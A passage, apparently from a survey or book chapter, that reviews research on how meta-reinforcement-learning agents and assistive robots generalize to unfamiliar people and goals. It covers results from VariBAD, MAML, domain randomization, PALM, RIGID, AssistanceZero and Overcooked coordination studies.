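Lee and Chung compared VariBAD with RL², a simpler agent in which one recurrent network receives the past actions and rewards and adapts only through its memory. Both achieved the best possible return on the training goals by the fourth round. On the test goals, VariBAD failed in most cases. RL² did well on them early in training but got worse as it fitted the 18 training goals more closely. A developer who tracked only the training goals would have missed this decline. Developers who measure an assistant's progress only with simulated people could likewise miss a decline in how it does with real people.

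Lee and Chung's remedy, Latent Dynamics Mixture, adds imaginary tasks to training. Fourteen copies of the agent practise on real training tasks, and two more practise on mixtures of them. To make a mixture, the program computes a random weighted sum of the first fourteen copies' task vectors, $m_1, \ldots, m_{14}$, and a decoder turns it into rewards. For instance, mixing "go east" with "go north" can produce "go north-east". The resulting agent reached 19 of the 27 test goals on average. In one example, it searched the training cells first, moved on to the others when it found nothing, and went directly to the goal from the second round on.

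At first the decoder gave high rewards only to the 18 training cells, whatever mixture it received. Lee and Chung randomly hid the agent's position from the decoder 70% of the time, which forced it to rely on $m$. Without this step the method barely improved on RL².

With this adjustment, the network that inferred tasks placed unfamiliar goals sensibly, between the training goals on either side. Policies trained only on the original goals still failed to reach most of the unfamiliar ones. This fits the second of the two predicted problems, because a usable belief doesn't help a policy that wasn't trained with it.

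Similar results held for simulated robots. A four-legged robot was trained to run in four directions at right angles, then tested on the diagonals. A two-legged robot was trained at speeds of 0 to 0.5 and 3 to 3.5, then tested at speeds from 0.75 to 2.75. Latent Dynamics Mixture did best among the agents that had not trained on the test tasks. A version of VariBAD trained on the full range did better still, so VariBAD's design could handle these tasks and lacked only the training on them.

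More recent methods still perform worse outside their training range. In *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Nakhaei, Luck and colleagues (2026) studied agents that learn from recorded data. In most experiments, the largest of three sources of prediction error was a wrong inference about which task the agent faced. Their method improved generalization, but entirely new environments in a robot-arm benchmark remained difficult for every method they tried. More varied training environments helped. *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that earlier methods such as CORRO perform adequately on tasks from the training distribution but significantly worse on others. Its own method, MetaSTAR, reached high returns on the unfamiliar tasks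 within one episode.

### Frozen memory or continued learning

RL² and VariBAD keep their weights fixed after training, so the agent applies the same function from histories to actions whatever a new person does. There may be no history that makes this function produce the actions she wants.

MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning) works differently. It trains a set of starting weights $\phi$ from which a few steps of ordinary reinforcement learning produce a good policy for a new task. On task $i$, the first such step is

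$$\phi_i = \phi + \alpha \nabla_\phi J_i(\phi),$$

where $J_i$ is the expected return on that task and $\alpha$ is the step size. The gradient comes from the new task's own rewards, so it can lead towards good behaviour even if no training task called for anything similar. A poor starting point delays this learning but need not prevent it.

Xiong and colleagues tested whether this advantage holds in practice. They scored each agent's return after adapting to an unfamiliar task on a scale where 0 is the return of an untrained network and 1 is that of an agent trained on the task from scratch. They also tested versions of RL² and VariBAD whose weights kept changing on the new task. These are the average scores for three kinds of task:

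| | Navigation | Navigation, sparse reward | Running at a set speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| RL², weights fixed | −0.49 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| RL², still learning | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| VariBAD, weights fixed | −0.20 | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| VariBAD, still learning | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.99 |

In the navigation task, the agent starts at the centre of a circle and must find a goal on its edge. Training goals came from one quarter of the circle and test goals from another. The two frozen agents did worse than an untrained network, and the reward, which is minus the distance to the goal, may explain this. An agent that never leaves the centre is always 1 unit from the goal, while one that heads for the opposite edge ends up 2 units away. A trained agent can therefore do worse than one that does nothing, because it acts on a wrong belief about where the goal is.

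The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* by Hoppmann and Scholz (2026) reaches a different conclusion about the running task, where returns are negative and values closer to zero are better. On unfamiliar speeds, RL² scores about −150 almost from the start, while MAML scores between −400 and −500. On familiar speeds, RL² scores about −25 and MAML about −150. Hoppmann and Scholz took these values from plots in an earlier paper and could not determine why RL² does so well.

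The results probably disagree because they were measured after different amounts of learning. Xiong and colleagues allowed two million steps (10,000 episodes) of learning on each new running task and measured the best performance reached. The survey reports how RL² performs almost immediately. Someone with a new assistant would mostly experience those early episodes, in which RL² does better than MAML but much worse than it does on familiar tasks.

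Continued learning also needs rewards. In the sparse version of the navigation task, the agent gets no reward until it comes close to the goal. MAML explored only the part of the circle where training goals had been and never earned a reward, so its gradient stayed at zero. Frozen VariBAD, trained to go left, also kept going left when the goal was on the right. When VariBAD continued to learn, the changes to its weights made it wander, and it sometimes found the goal by accident.

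In an assistance game, the agent is worse off because it never observes the reward. The person would have to rate what the agent does, and rating 10,000 episodes isn't feasible for most people. If the agent instead learned from rewards it inferred from her behaviour, it would infer them using the same mistaken belief, and so would tend to get better at serving the wrong type of person.

### Randomized simulators

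If networks do better in gaps within their training range than beyond its edge, one response is to widen the range until it covers real-world conditions. Robotics has the most experience with this approach, through domain randomization.

Tobin and colleagues trained a network to locate objects in simulated images. They randomly varied the textures, lighting and camera position without trying to make the images realistic. In real photographs, the network located objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. A robot arm using the network picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts, some of them in heavy clutter.

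OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) automated the choice of ranges. Training began in a single simulated environment with fixed settings, such as the size of the cube and the friction of the fingers. The training program regularly tested the policy at the edge of each setting's current range, then widened the range if the policy did well there and narrowed it if the policy did badly. The policy had a memory, so it could adjust to whatever environment it was in.

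Policies trained on wider ranges did better on the real hand. The best one succeeded in 60% of attempts on cubes that needed 15 rotations and in 20% of attempts on the hardest scrambles, which needed 26. It also kept working, though less well, when the researchers put a rubber glove on the hand, tied two fingers together or covered it with a blanket, none of which the simulator had included.

In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) explain how such training can succeed without real-world data. They assume that the real world is one of the environments in the simulator's range. A policy with memory can then identify the real environment as it acts. Under certain conditions, its average loss per step, compared with the best policy for that environment, shrinks towards zero as the number of steps grows.

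A short calculation shows how much depends on the assumption. Let $G(\theta)$ be the amount a policy loses in environment $\theta$ compared with the best policy for that environment. It is never negative, so the average loss in training, $\bar{G} = \sum_\theta p(\theta) G(\theta)$, is at least as large as any single term of the sum. For the real environment $\theta^*$, therefore,

$$G(\theta^*) \le \frac{\bar{G}}{p(\theta^*)}.$$

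If the simulator has 100 equally likely environments, the loss in the real one is at most 100 times the average. The occupant who likes 24 degrees appeared in one of every thousand training episodes, so the limit for that occupant is 1,000 times the average. If $p(\theta^*) = 0$, there is no limit, however small the average training loss.

Liu (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, allows the training and test distributions to differ. For rewards between 0 and 1, the average return on test tasks falls below the training return by at most the sum of three terms, of which the first is

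$$\frac{\sqrt{2\,D(P \,\|\, Q)}}{1-\gamma},$$

where $P$ is the training distribution, $Q$ is the test distribution and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. A second term, for how closely the agent has fitted its particular set of training tasks, shrinks as their number grows. The mismatch term does not contain the number of tasks, so more samples from the same distribution leave it unchanged.

The guarantee gives no useful bound once $D(P \,\|\, Q)$ reaches one half, since no policy can earn more than $1/(1-\gamma)$. It can also be very loose. If 1% of the test population is off-support and the rest matches training, the divergence is about 0.01 and the mismatch term allows a loss of 14% of the maximum return, but failing that 1% completely would lower the average return by at most 1% of the maximum. Like the guarantees of Simchowitz and colleagues, this one covers only the population average.

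Liu extends that earlier work with a way to divide the mismatch into differences in starting states, transitions and rewards. If the person counts as part of the environment, a behaviour shift changes only the transitions. A preference shift also changes the rewards, which is a problem for the method. If rewards are deterministic and the two kinds of people value even one outcome differently, the divergence between their rewards is infinite.

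The divergence $D(P \,\|\, Q)$ is also infinite if training includes tasks that never occur in the test, and domain randomization deliberately includes such tasks. Liu derives a separate bound for agents that train broadly and then face a narrower set of tasks. In that bound, adding training tasks mostly unrelated to the target brings limited benefit and can loosen the guarantee. A looser guarantee doesn't prove that the agent gets worse, but it doesn't support the idea that any additional variety must help.

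### Average, worst case or regret

Once a range is set, designers still have to decide how much each person in it should count. The return $J$ weights people by how common they are, but there are alternatives. Suppose an assistant has to cook dinner before it knows anything about its guest. The table gives each guest's rating out of 10:

| | Likes spice (80%) | Dislikes spice (15%) | Has an upset stomach (5%) | Average |
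|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curry | 10 | 2 | 1 | 8.35 |
| Pasta | 7 | 7 | 1 | 6.70 |
| Plain rice | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.00 |

An agent that maximizes the average rating cooks curry, and one that maximizes the lowest rating cooks rice, which nobody rates below 3. A third agent minimizes the largest regret, where regret is the gap between a guest's rating of the dish served and their highest rating for any of these dishes. It cooks pasta, because the largest regret is 3 for pasta (the guest who likes spice), 5 for curry (the guest who dislikes spice) and 7 for rice (the guest who likes spice).

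A known weakness of the worst-case rule is that the hardest person to please controls the choice. If the designers add a guest who rates every dish 0, the lowest rating is 0 whatever the agent cooks, so the rule can't distinguish between the dishes. Regret avoids this problem because it measures how much lower a guest rates the chosen dish than their favorite, and that difference is always 0 for a guest who rates every dish the same.

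In *Model-based Adversarial Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Thomas and colleagues (2021) trained agents to minimize their largest regret across tasks, where regret is how far a policy falls short of the best one for the task. Their method, AdMRL, learns a model of how a simulated robot moves and uses it to find a policy for the current task. It then estimates the policy's regret, changes the task in the direction that increases it, and trains on the new task.

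Lin and colleagues trained a four-legged robot to match target velocities with both components between −3 and 3. They compared AdMRL with versions that used the same kind of model but drew training tasks at random, and tested all of them on velocities at the edge of a larger square, from −5 to 5. AdMRL had a much smaller shortfall there, and its model predicted the robot's movements more accurately. In a similar experiment, AdMRL quickly moved on to difficult tasks at the boundary of the training range, which random sampling seldom reached.

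This is good evidence that the choice of training tasks affects what happens beyond the training range. It is weaker evidence about serving an unfamiliar person, because AdMRL receives the formula for the reward with each new task. The robot is given its target velocity and only has to learn how to move. AdMRL also needs the whole family of possible rewards in advance, and Lin and colleagues note that without one, even defining the worst case is hard.

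The dinner table has no column for someone who wants fish, so none of the three rules accounts for her. Adding one would help her only if the designers also added a dish she likes.

Broader training can also make things worse for everyone else. If the designers give the three guests equal weight, pasta averages 5 and curry 4.3, so the agent switches to pasta. If 80% of real guests like spice, as before, the switch lowers the real average from 8.35 to 6.70.

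When an agent can learn about its guest, part of the drawback of wider training is delay. In Lee and Chung's grid, agents trained on all the goals searched the test cells before they reached the outermost training cells, so in the first round they earned less on the training goals than agents trained without the other 27. An assistant that allows for more kinds of people will likewise need more questions or trials to work out what an ordinary person wants.

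Dividing up the training also creates trade-offs. The further Lee and Chung set their mixtures to reach beyond the outermost training goals, the better the agent did on goals out there and the worse it did on goals in the gaps between training goals. On the running task, when two of the 16 copies of the agent practised on imaginary tasks, its test return soon fell to that of RL², and when five did, it had trouble learning the original tasks. But with well-chosen settings, Latent Dynamics Mixture beat RL² on the robots' training tasks as well, even though it spent part of its training on imaginary ones.

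### How far a preference resembles friction

The success of domain randomization is encouraging for simulated principals, but uncertainty about friction is unusually easy to handle. Friction is a single number that an engineer can measure, and physics limits its plausible values, so designers who aren't sure of the exact value can choose a range that almost certainly contains it.

Nobody has a comparable list for preferences. OpenAI's procedure widened the range of each setting automatically, but engineers had chosen which settings to vary. In the example of the heated flat, the procedure could add lower temperatures but not the noise of the boiler. Chen and colleagues assume that reality lies somewhere in the range, and this is therefore much harder to defend for a person's wishes than for a robot's surroundings.

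The robot hand also had a known goal, which was the same in every simulated environment. Only the response of the cube and the fingers varied. In this respect, domain randomization resembles behaviour shift and offers little direct evidence about preference shift.

Another difference is that people react to the agent's mistakes. A cube's friction doesn't change when the hand handles it badly, but an occupant who has spent a week in a cold room may turn the dial to 30, buy an electric heater or stop using the assistant. Designers can write rules that give simulated people such reactions, but real people may follow different rules.

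Regret raises its own problem because it requires a common scale. For a robot, a shortfall of one metre per second means the same in every task. But the designers have to assume that two guests use the ratings in the same way to say that pasta leaves one 3 points worse off and the other 2.

OpenAI's simulator had no setting for the glove or the blanket, but their effects were probably close to those of things it did vary, such as friction. An unlisted preference can overlap with listed ones in the same way, so an assistant can sometimes serve it without identifying it. For example, an occupant who hates the noise of the boiler may turn the dial down to 17. An assistant that infers that she likes a cool room will run the boiler less, which is what she wanted. The mistake starts to matter on the first cold night, when she wants the room at 21 with the boiler silent, and would have been happy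 for the heating to run that afternoon while she was out.

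## What happens when an assistance experiment holds people or goals out on purpose?

He and colleagues expected that a robot built to help people would probably meet someone its simulator did not cover. They therefore left part of their simulated population out of training, then measured how much worse the robot did with those simulated people.

### A target that nobody in training wanted

In the simpler of their two main tasks, each person has a hidden target on a circle. A two-link robot arm has to move the person, represented by a point on a flat surface, to that target. When the arm touches the person, they push back at a right angle to the direction of the target, with a strength that varies from person to person. The robot can work out the target from this push, but it has to make contact first, and an episode lasts only 40 steps.

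The 36 training people have target angles from $-\pi$ to $\pi/2$, and the 12 test people have angles from $\pi/2$ to $\pi$. This is a preference shift, since the test people want new targets but follow the same rule when they push. A robot that had learned the general rule could help the test people as well as it helps the training people.

The harder task uses Assistive Gym, a simulator of caregiving. A seated person has an itch somewhere on an arm, and a wheelchair-mounted robot has 100 steps to scratch it without knowing where it is. He and colleagues divided the arms into four regions, trained the robot with itches in three of them and tested it with itches in the fourth. Each simulated person is controlled by a neural network, rather than a formula, that trained together with a robot for the same reward. He and colleagues also penalized the simulated people for moving, which made them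 more likely to hold the itchy spot out for the robot than to try to scratch it themselves.

The scratching task has three versions. In the first, all the itches lie along a line. The second allows itches anywhere on the arms, and the third adds people with different levels of activity.

### Learning a map of people

Their method, PALM (Prediction-based Assistive Latent eMbedding), has an encoder that summarizes the history so far for a separate policy, as VariBAD does. VariBAD's encoder learns by predicting rewards and states, but a robot that meets a new patient receives no rewards. PALM's encoder learns by predicting what the person will do next, and the robot can check those predictions by tracking the person's movements.

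The encoder is a recurrent network that takes in the last four steps and outputs $z$, a list of four numbers that serves as the person's position on a map. A decoder turns $z$ into a prediction $\hat{a}^H_{t+1}$ of the person's next movement. Training minimizes

$$\left\| \hat{a}^H_{t+1} - a^H_{t+1} \right\|^2 + c \cdot D\big(q(z \mid h_t) \,\|\, \mathcal{N}\big),$$

where $a^H_{t+1}$ is the movement the person actually makes, $q(z \mid h_t)$ is the encoder's output given the recent history, $\mathcal{N}$ is a standard bell curve and $c$ is a small weight. The first term penalizes bad predictions. The second keeps the map smooth, so that people who behave alike end up close together.

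The policy chooses the robot's action from $z$ and the current observation. It learns partly from rewards but mostly by imitating the expert robot that originally trained with that simulated person, and no such expert exists for a new person.

PALM can keep learning about the new person. The robot works with them for 2,500 steps, then takes one to five gradient steps on the same prediction loss. This improves the map without asking the person to rate anything. The policy that uses the map does not change.

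The table gives rewards relative to an oracle's, for PALM and for a plain recurrent network that turns the history directly into actions:

| | PALM, training people | PALM, test people | PALM, test people after adapting | Recurrent network, training people | Recurrent network, test people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Scratching, itches on a line | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.25 |
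| Scratching, whole arm | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Scratching, varied activity | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

PALM's reward was nearly half lower with the test people than with the training people in the reaching task, and about a third lower in the simplest scratching task. In that scratching task, the recurrent network did slightly better than PALM with the training people, but its reward fell by two thirds with the test people.

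Adaptation recovered only 0.05 of the 0.34 lost in reaching, and 0.03 of the 0.27 lost in the simplest scratching task. Even these gains are uncertain, because He and colleagues trained each version only three times and the results varied between runs by more than the gains.

It is also unclear how much predicting movements helps. Without prediction, PALM's reward with the test people fell from 0.38 to 0.30 in reaching, but in the simplest scratching task it was 0.50, compared with 0.48 for the full method before adaptation. Something else must explain PALM's large lead over the recurrent network in that scratching task. It may be that PALM's policy receives the current observation directly, while the recurrent network's policy receives only the summary.

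### The missing arc

He and colleagues plotted the maps that the methods had learned for the reaching task. If PALM trains with people from the whole circle, its map looks like a ring with a small blob in the middle. A person's place on the ring corresponds to their target angle, although nobody gave PALM the angles. The blob contains the moments before first contact, when the robot can't yet tell people apart.

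With a quarter of the people held out, the training people filled only part of the ring. PALM placed the held-out people in the missing arc, roughly where they belonged, and adaptation filled in more of it. None of the rival methods produced a ring. One of them learned from labels that the designers wrote for each simulated person, and He and colleagues suspect those labels contained too little information about how the person behaves.

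If the encoder puts the test people in about the right place, a likely reason the reward still falls to 0.38 is that the policy never trained on positions in the missing arc. Zintgraf and colleagues predicted this weakness for VariBAD, and Lee and Chung's grid results fit this explanation. It would also explain why adaptation helps so little, since adaptation improves the map but doesn't change the policy. But He and colleagues did not measure how much of the lost reward comes from the encoder and how much from the policy.

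### Telling the robot what the person wants

A later benchmark gets closer to separating the two, because its robot doesn't have to infer preferences. *Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2025) simulates five caregiving tasks, including feeding and toothbrushing. Its simulated people differ in how fast and how firmly they like the robot to move, how much they mind it repeatedly breaking and renewing contact, and how much weight they give to each of these. The robot receives all this as seven numbers.

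Hinckeldey and colleagues trained the robot with five simulated people and tested it with 625 others. For training, they chose the five who cared most about speed, to make the test people as unfamiliar as possible. The robot earned significantly less reward with the test people. Almost all of the loss was in the part of the reward that measures preferences, so the robot could still do the tasks, but not in the way these people liked.

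So a robot can have an exact description of someone's preferences and still not act on it, because five examples are far too few to teach a network what the seven numbers in that description mean. The loss shrank considerably when the researchers trained with more people or picked the training people at random. Wider coverage is therefore effective here, but only for preferences that the seven numbers can describe.

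Simulated people can also hide a robot's failure by doing part of its job. When He and colleagues tested PALM on a third task, washing a patch of skin on the forearm, its advantage over other methods was smaller than in scratching. They suggest that a robot can succeed just by staying in contact with the arm if the simulated person has learned to turn the patch towards the sponge. A real patient may not be able to turn their arm this way.

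*Learning Robot Policies for Whole-Body Mobility Assistance via Dynamic Human Motion Generation* (2026) checks for this problem with a robot that helps a simulated person stand up from a seat. The researchers reran 60 successful attempts with the same simulated person but stopped the lift partway, and the person failed to stand in all 60. They also found that training with simulated people of varied physical capability made the robot more robust. When they trained with only one level of capability, people at a quarter of full capability were better training partners than people at full capability, perhaps because they put the robot through more demanding situations. A designer who cannot cover everyone may therefore gain more from simulating difficult cases than typical ones, at least for strength, which unlike most preferences has an obvious difficult end.

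### Familiar wishes, unfamiliar movements

He and colleagues expect PALM to fail with an adversarial person because it has no safe behaviour to fall back on. Four of the five researchers behind PALM later studied how badly assistive robots fail when people move unexpectedly. In *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier*, He, Erickson and colleagues (2023) point out that almost any robot will fail if a simulated person can move arbitrarily, so such failures reveal little about ordinary use. Failures are more worrying when the person moves almost normally.

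Their method, RIGID, looks for these cases by training simulated people to make the robot fail. Each adversary $\pi'$ maximizes

$$-J(\pi', \pi_R) - \lambda\, D_{\chi^2}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_H),$$

where $J$ is the shared return, $\pi_R$ the robot's policy, $\pi_H$ the simulated person it trained with, and $D_{\chi^2}$ a measure of how differently the adversary and that person behave. A second network, the discriminator, estimates this difference by learning to tell their movements apart. If $\lambda$ is zero, the adversary only sabotages. If $\lambda$ is very large, it moves just like the original person.

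RIGID trains 54 adversaries for each robot, with different values of $\lambda$, and scores each adversary on its naturalness and on how badly the robot does. Naturalness is how often the discriminator classifies the adversary's movements as the original person's. When the two scores are plotted against each other, the outermost points form a frontier that shows the worst failure RIGID found at each level of naturalness. A smaller area under the frontier means a more robust robot.

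The first robots tested with RIGID had scratched the itch in nearly 100% of attempts with the person they trained with. RIGID still found many adversaries that moved fairly naturally and made the robots fail. The itch was in one of the same two places as in training, so this is a behaviour shift.

The researchers then tested two of the robots with real people in virtual reality. Eight novices let the robots scratch them, and one of the researchers deliberately tried to make the robots fail. RIGID had already found failures at least as bad as any these people caused, at the same level of naturalness. The researcher found one robot easier to break because extending an arm was enough to send the robot into an unstable spin. That robot also had the larger area under its frontier.

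This is some evidence that simulated adversaries can predict trouble with real people, but the novices' movements were constrained. They had watched three successful runs and were told to make similar movements in their own way. "Natural" in this study also means similar to one simulated person, because the discriminator was trained on 40 recordings of that person. A real patient with a tremor could score as unnatural while moving normally for them.

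He and colleagues also compared several ways of training the robot:

| Training | Area under the frontier (lower is better) | Success with natural movements |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.630 | 100% |
| Three simulated people | 0.584 | 83% |
| PALM | 0.668 | 95% |
| Ordinary training, then RIGID's adversaries | 0.473 | 100% |

The paper describes the existing robust methods as improvements on ordinary reinforcement learning, but PALM's area is larger. The difference is small and the frontiers vary from run to run, so this doesn't show that PALM makes robots less robust. Still, PALM trained with people whose itches were all over both arms, and this variety in what people wanted did not measurably protect it from people who moved unusually.

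The adversaries were more useful as training partners. They made up about 15% of the simulated people in the last row's extra training, and the area fell by a quarter without reducing the robot's success. But the adversaries in training and testing came from the same method, so the robot may have learned to handle the particular kind of strange behavior that RIGID generates.

Robots trained in simulation can work on real bodies. In *GenPHRI*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to generate simulated care scenes from a written request such as "scratch a person's right forearm", and trained robots on variations of those scenes. With no further training, the robots completed about 80% of the task on 12 real people, a modest drop from about 90% in simulation. But the written request determined what the robot should do, so the study could not test what happens when a participant wants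 something else.

### Searching through houses the assistant can't see

The hidden preference so far has been an angle, a spot on an arm or seven numbers. In the Minecraft game of Laidlaw and colleagues, the assistant has to infer which of over $10^{400}$ possible houses the person wants. The person and the assistant place and break blocks in an 11 by 10 by 10 grid. Both earn +1 for an action that brings the building one step closer to the house the person wants and −1 for an action that takes it one step further away.

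An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to build almost nothing. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, and its reward also depended on what the person did, which made the effect of its own actions hard to detect. Even after the researchers changed the reward and added training signals, it built only 7% of the house.

They instead developed AssistanceZero, a method based on AlphaZero, which learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by searching through possible moves. AlphaZero can look ahead because it is given the rules and what counts as winning. An assistant isn't told what the person will do next or which house they want, so AssistanceZero trains a recurrent network to predict both.

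Each search starts from the history so far. The program picks a promising action for the assistant, draws a human action from the network's predictions and works out what the grid would look like. It then estimates the reward by averaging over the houses the person might want:

$$\hat{R}(h, a^H, a^R) = \sum_{\theta} R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)\, \hat{p}(\theta \mid h'),$$

where $h'$ is the history after both actions. The program continues in this way until it reaches a history that it has not yet tried. There the network estimates the reward still to come, and the program uses this estimate to update its ratings of the actions that led there. After 100 rounds of this in training, the assistant favours the actions that the search chose most often.

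The sum runs over an enormous number of houses, but the program never has to list them because the reward for a block depends only on what belongs in that cell. For each cell, the network predicts the probability of each of ten block types, including air. These predictions can also describe a house that was in no training episode, whereas a list of eight temperatures can't express a ninth. They never give any block type a probability of exactly zero.

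An assistant's predictions can still be badly wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues found that their assistant's network tended to fit the most recent training houses too closely, so they added a penalty for moving away from its earlier predictions. Without the penalty, the assistant's share of the building work fell from about 25% to 18%.

In tests on houses absent from training, the assistant built 27% of the house alongside a simulated person that imitates real players. The simulated person needed 158 building actions with the assistant and 200 alone. The assistant did equally well when the researchers turned the search off after training, apparently because the network had already learned what it could from the search.

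### Which simulated person makes the best training partner?

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models. Two were trained, with PPO and AlphaZero, only to build the house efficiently. Three were trained to imitate real players, using recordings of five people over 18 games. One learned from the games people played alone, one from the games with a human assistant, and one from both. The last three add search to each of these imitators, using a method called piKL, so that the model makes progress on the house while playing much as a person would.

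A good human model should predict what real people do and build about as fast as they do. The table shows four of the eight, with the imitator and the piKL model that used all the recordings:

| | Cross-entropy with people playing alone (lower is better) | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 75% |
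| Real people | – | 80% |

Cross-entropy is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to what the person actually did. A score of 1.98 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%, and a score of 12.23 to about one in 200,000. The efficient builders therefore describe people very poorly. The imitator predicts individual actions best, but its small errors accumulate, and it falls far behind real players over a whole game.

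The search in the piKL models never tries some actions and so gives them a probability of zero. If a real person takes even one of those actions, the cross-entropy becomes infinite. Laidlaw and colleagues replaced the search's output with an approximation that gives every action some probability, and they also used this version to train assistants. Designers can make this kind of fix without knowing what the people left out of a human model are like, but it is much harder to do the same for preferences.

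They then trained one assistant with each human model and tested each assistant with all eight. Most assistants reduced the number of actions the simulated person needed without leaving more of the house unfinished, even with models they had not trained with. Assistants trained with piKL models did best overall. Those trained with the two efficient builders did worst, because working only with a near-perfect builder prepared them poorly for the others.

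Cross-testing is an easy way to look for behaviour shift before involving real people. Here it covers a limited range of play, because six of the eight models come from the same recordings of five players. Someone who plays differently from those five could play unlike any of those six models.

### Sixteen people and their assigned houses

The final test used real players and the assistant trained with the piKL model in the table. Laidlaw and colleagues recruited 16 participants and gave each a different house from the test set. The game displayed the house as a transparent blueprint that the assistant could not see. Each participant built the house once for practice, then four more times: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an imitation-trained assistant, and with an experienced human player. The order varied between participants because people build a house faster when they have built it before.

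The imitation-trained assistant was trained first on 10,000 simulated building sessions and then on recordings of a human expert assisting real players. Participants rated its helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.1 for AssistanceZero and 4.0 for the human expert. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than when they worked alone. Several features of real play did not exactly match anything in training, so these results are good evidence that AssistanceZero can cope with a moderate shift in behaviour.

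Participants were particularly impressed by how the assistant responded to corrections. When a participant broke one or two wrong blocks, the assistant often broke the other wrong ones as well. This works because a broken block is evidence about the house the assistant is trying to predict.

The evidence about preference shift is narrower because the test and training houses came from one collection. Real people built those houses after being asked to make any house they liked, so the goals reflect human taste better than a designer's formula would. But every goal was a house. An assistant that has learned what walls and roofs usually look like could help with a new house but hinder someone building a maze.

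The practice round also made the participants' actions easier to interpret, because they had already built the house once and had its blueprint in front of them when they started working with an assistant. People who build for themselves change their minds. They may build half a wall as an experiment, which the assistant would mistake for part of a plan.

The reward also depends only on the blocks. If someone loves building roofs and wants help only with digging the foundations, an assistant that finishes the roof for her still gets the full reward, and no value of $\theta$ in the game can represent her wish to build the roof herself.

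## What happens when agents trained with simulated partners play with humans?

Much of what researchers know about how trained agents work with real people comes from a cooking game called Overcooked. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 700 papers on zero-shot coordination that use it. An agent in Overcooked normally knows the goal, which is to deliver as much soup as possible, whereas the Minecraft assistant had to guess which house the person wanted. The game therefore mainly tests behaviour shift, although one group has used it to study partners with preferences of their own.

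### Conventions that people don't share

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built the research version of Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each delivery earns the team 20 points, and a game lasts 400 steps. In the Cramped Room kitchen, the cooks easily get in each other's way. In Forced Coordination, a counter separates them, so neither can make and serve soup alone. In Counter Circuit, passing onions across the central counter is faster than carrying them around it.

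Agents that play Go or StarCraft at expert level usually learn through self-play, practising against copies of themselves. Carroll and colleagues argue that this works because those games are competitive, so a human opponent's unexpected mistake can only help the agent. In a cooperative game, a partner's mistake hurts both players. In one of their examples, an agent goes left because a perfect partner would then make a move worth 8 points to the team. The actual partner makes the other move, and the team gets 1 point, the worst possible result.

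Self-play also produces conventions, which are arbitrary habits that work only if both players have them. In the Coordination Ring kitchen, self-play agents usually relied on both players moving in the same direction, clockwise or counterclockwise, during a given part of the task. People had no such rule, so the agents kept colliding with them until the people gave way. In another kitchen, the agents used only the top pot. They stood waiting for the person to deliver a soup from that pot while the person was filling the bottom one.

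To measure the problem, Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen, split the recordings in half, and trained an imitator on each half. They used one imitator as a training partner and the other, called the human proxy, to stand in for people in the tests. Self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves but much worse with the proxy, where they struggled even to match an agent that imitated people. An agent trained with the first imitator did far better with the proxy.

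Sixty people then each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the imitator scored higher than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. Its advantage was smaller than with the proxy, probably because people adapt. In Cramped Room, self-play agents kept taking one route to the serving counter even when a person was blocking it, and people learned to keep out of the way. The proxy could not learn to do this. Tests with a fixed human model can therefore exaggerate how badly an agent will do with people, who may adapt to it.

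*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows how fragile these conventions are. The researchers trained ten self-play agents that differed only in their random starting point. In Coordination Ring, an agent averaged 287 points with a copy of itself and 41 with one of the others. In Forced Coordination, the averages were 200 and 10. An agent that does this poorly with others trained the same way is unlikely to work well with an unfamiliar partner.

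### Building a population of partners

Recording people is expensive, and the recordings cover only those who took part. Strouse and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, presented a method called Fictitious Co-Play that needs no recordings. It has three steps:

1. Train several agents by self-play, each from different random starting weights. They tend to settle on different conventions.
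2. Save copies of each agent from earlier in its training as well as the finished version. The early copies play like beginners, so the pool varies in skill as well as in convention.
3. Freeze the whole pool and train a new agent, drawing a partner from the pool at random for each game.

The new agent $\pi_A$ learns to maximize its average score over the $N$ partners in the pool:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J(\pi_A, \pi_i).$$

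Training with a pool of simulated partners makes the agent a best response to that pool. The agent can't rely on any single convention, because the next partner may not share it. An agent with memory can also use the first part of a game to work out what kind of partner it has. The pool plays the same role as the prior over principals in an assistance game. Carroll and colleagues had already compared the idea to domain randomization.

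Agents trained this way scored significantly higher with people than self-play agents did, and higher than agents trained with a model that imitated human players. People also strongly preferred them as partners. So an agent can learn to be a good partner for people without any human data, at least when they share a goal.

### Partners with preferences of their own

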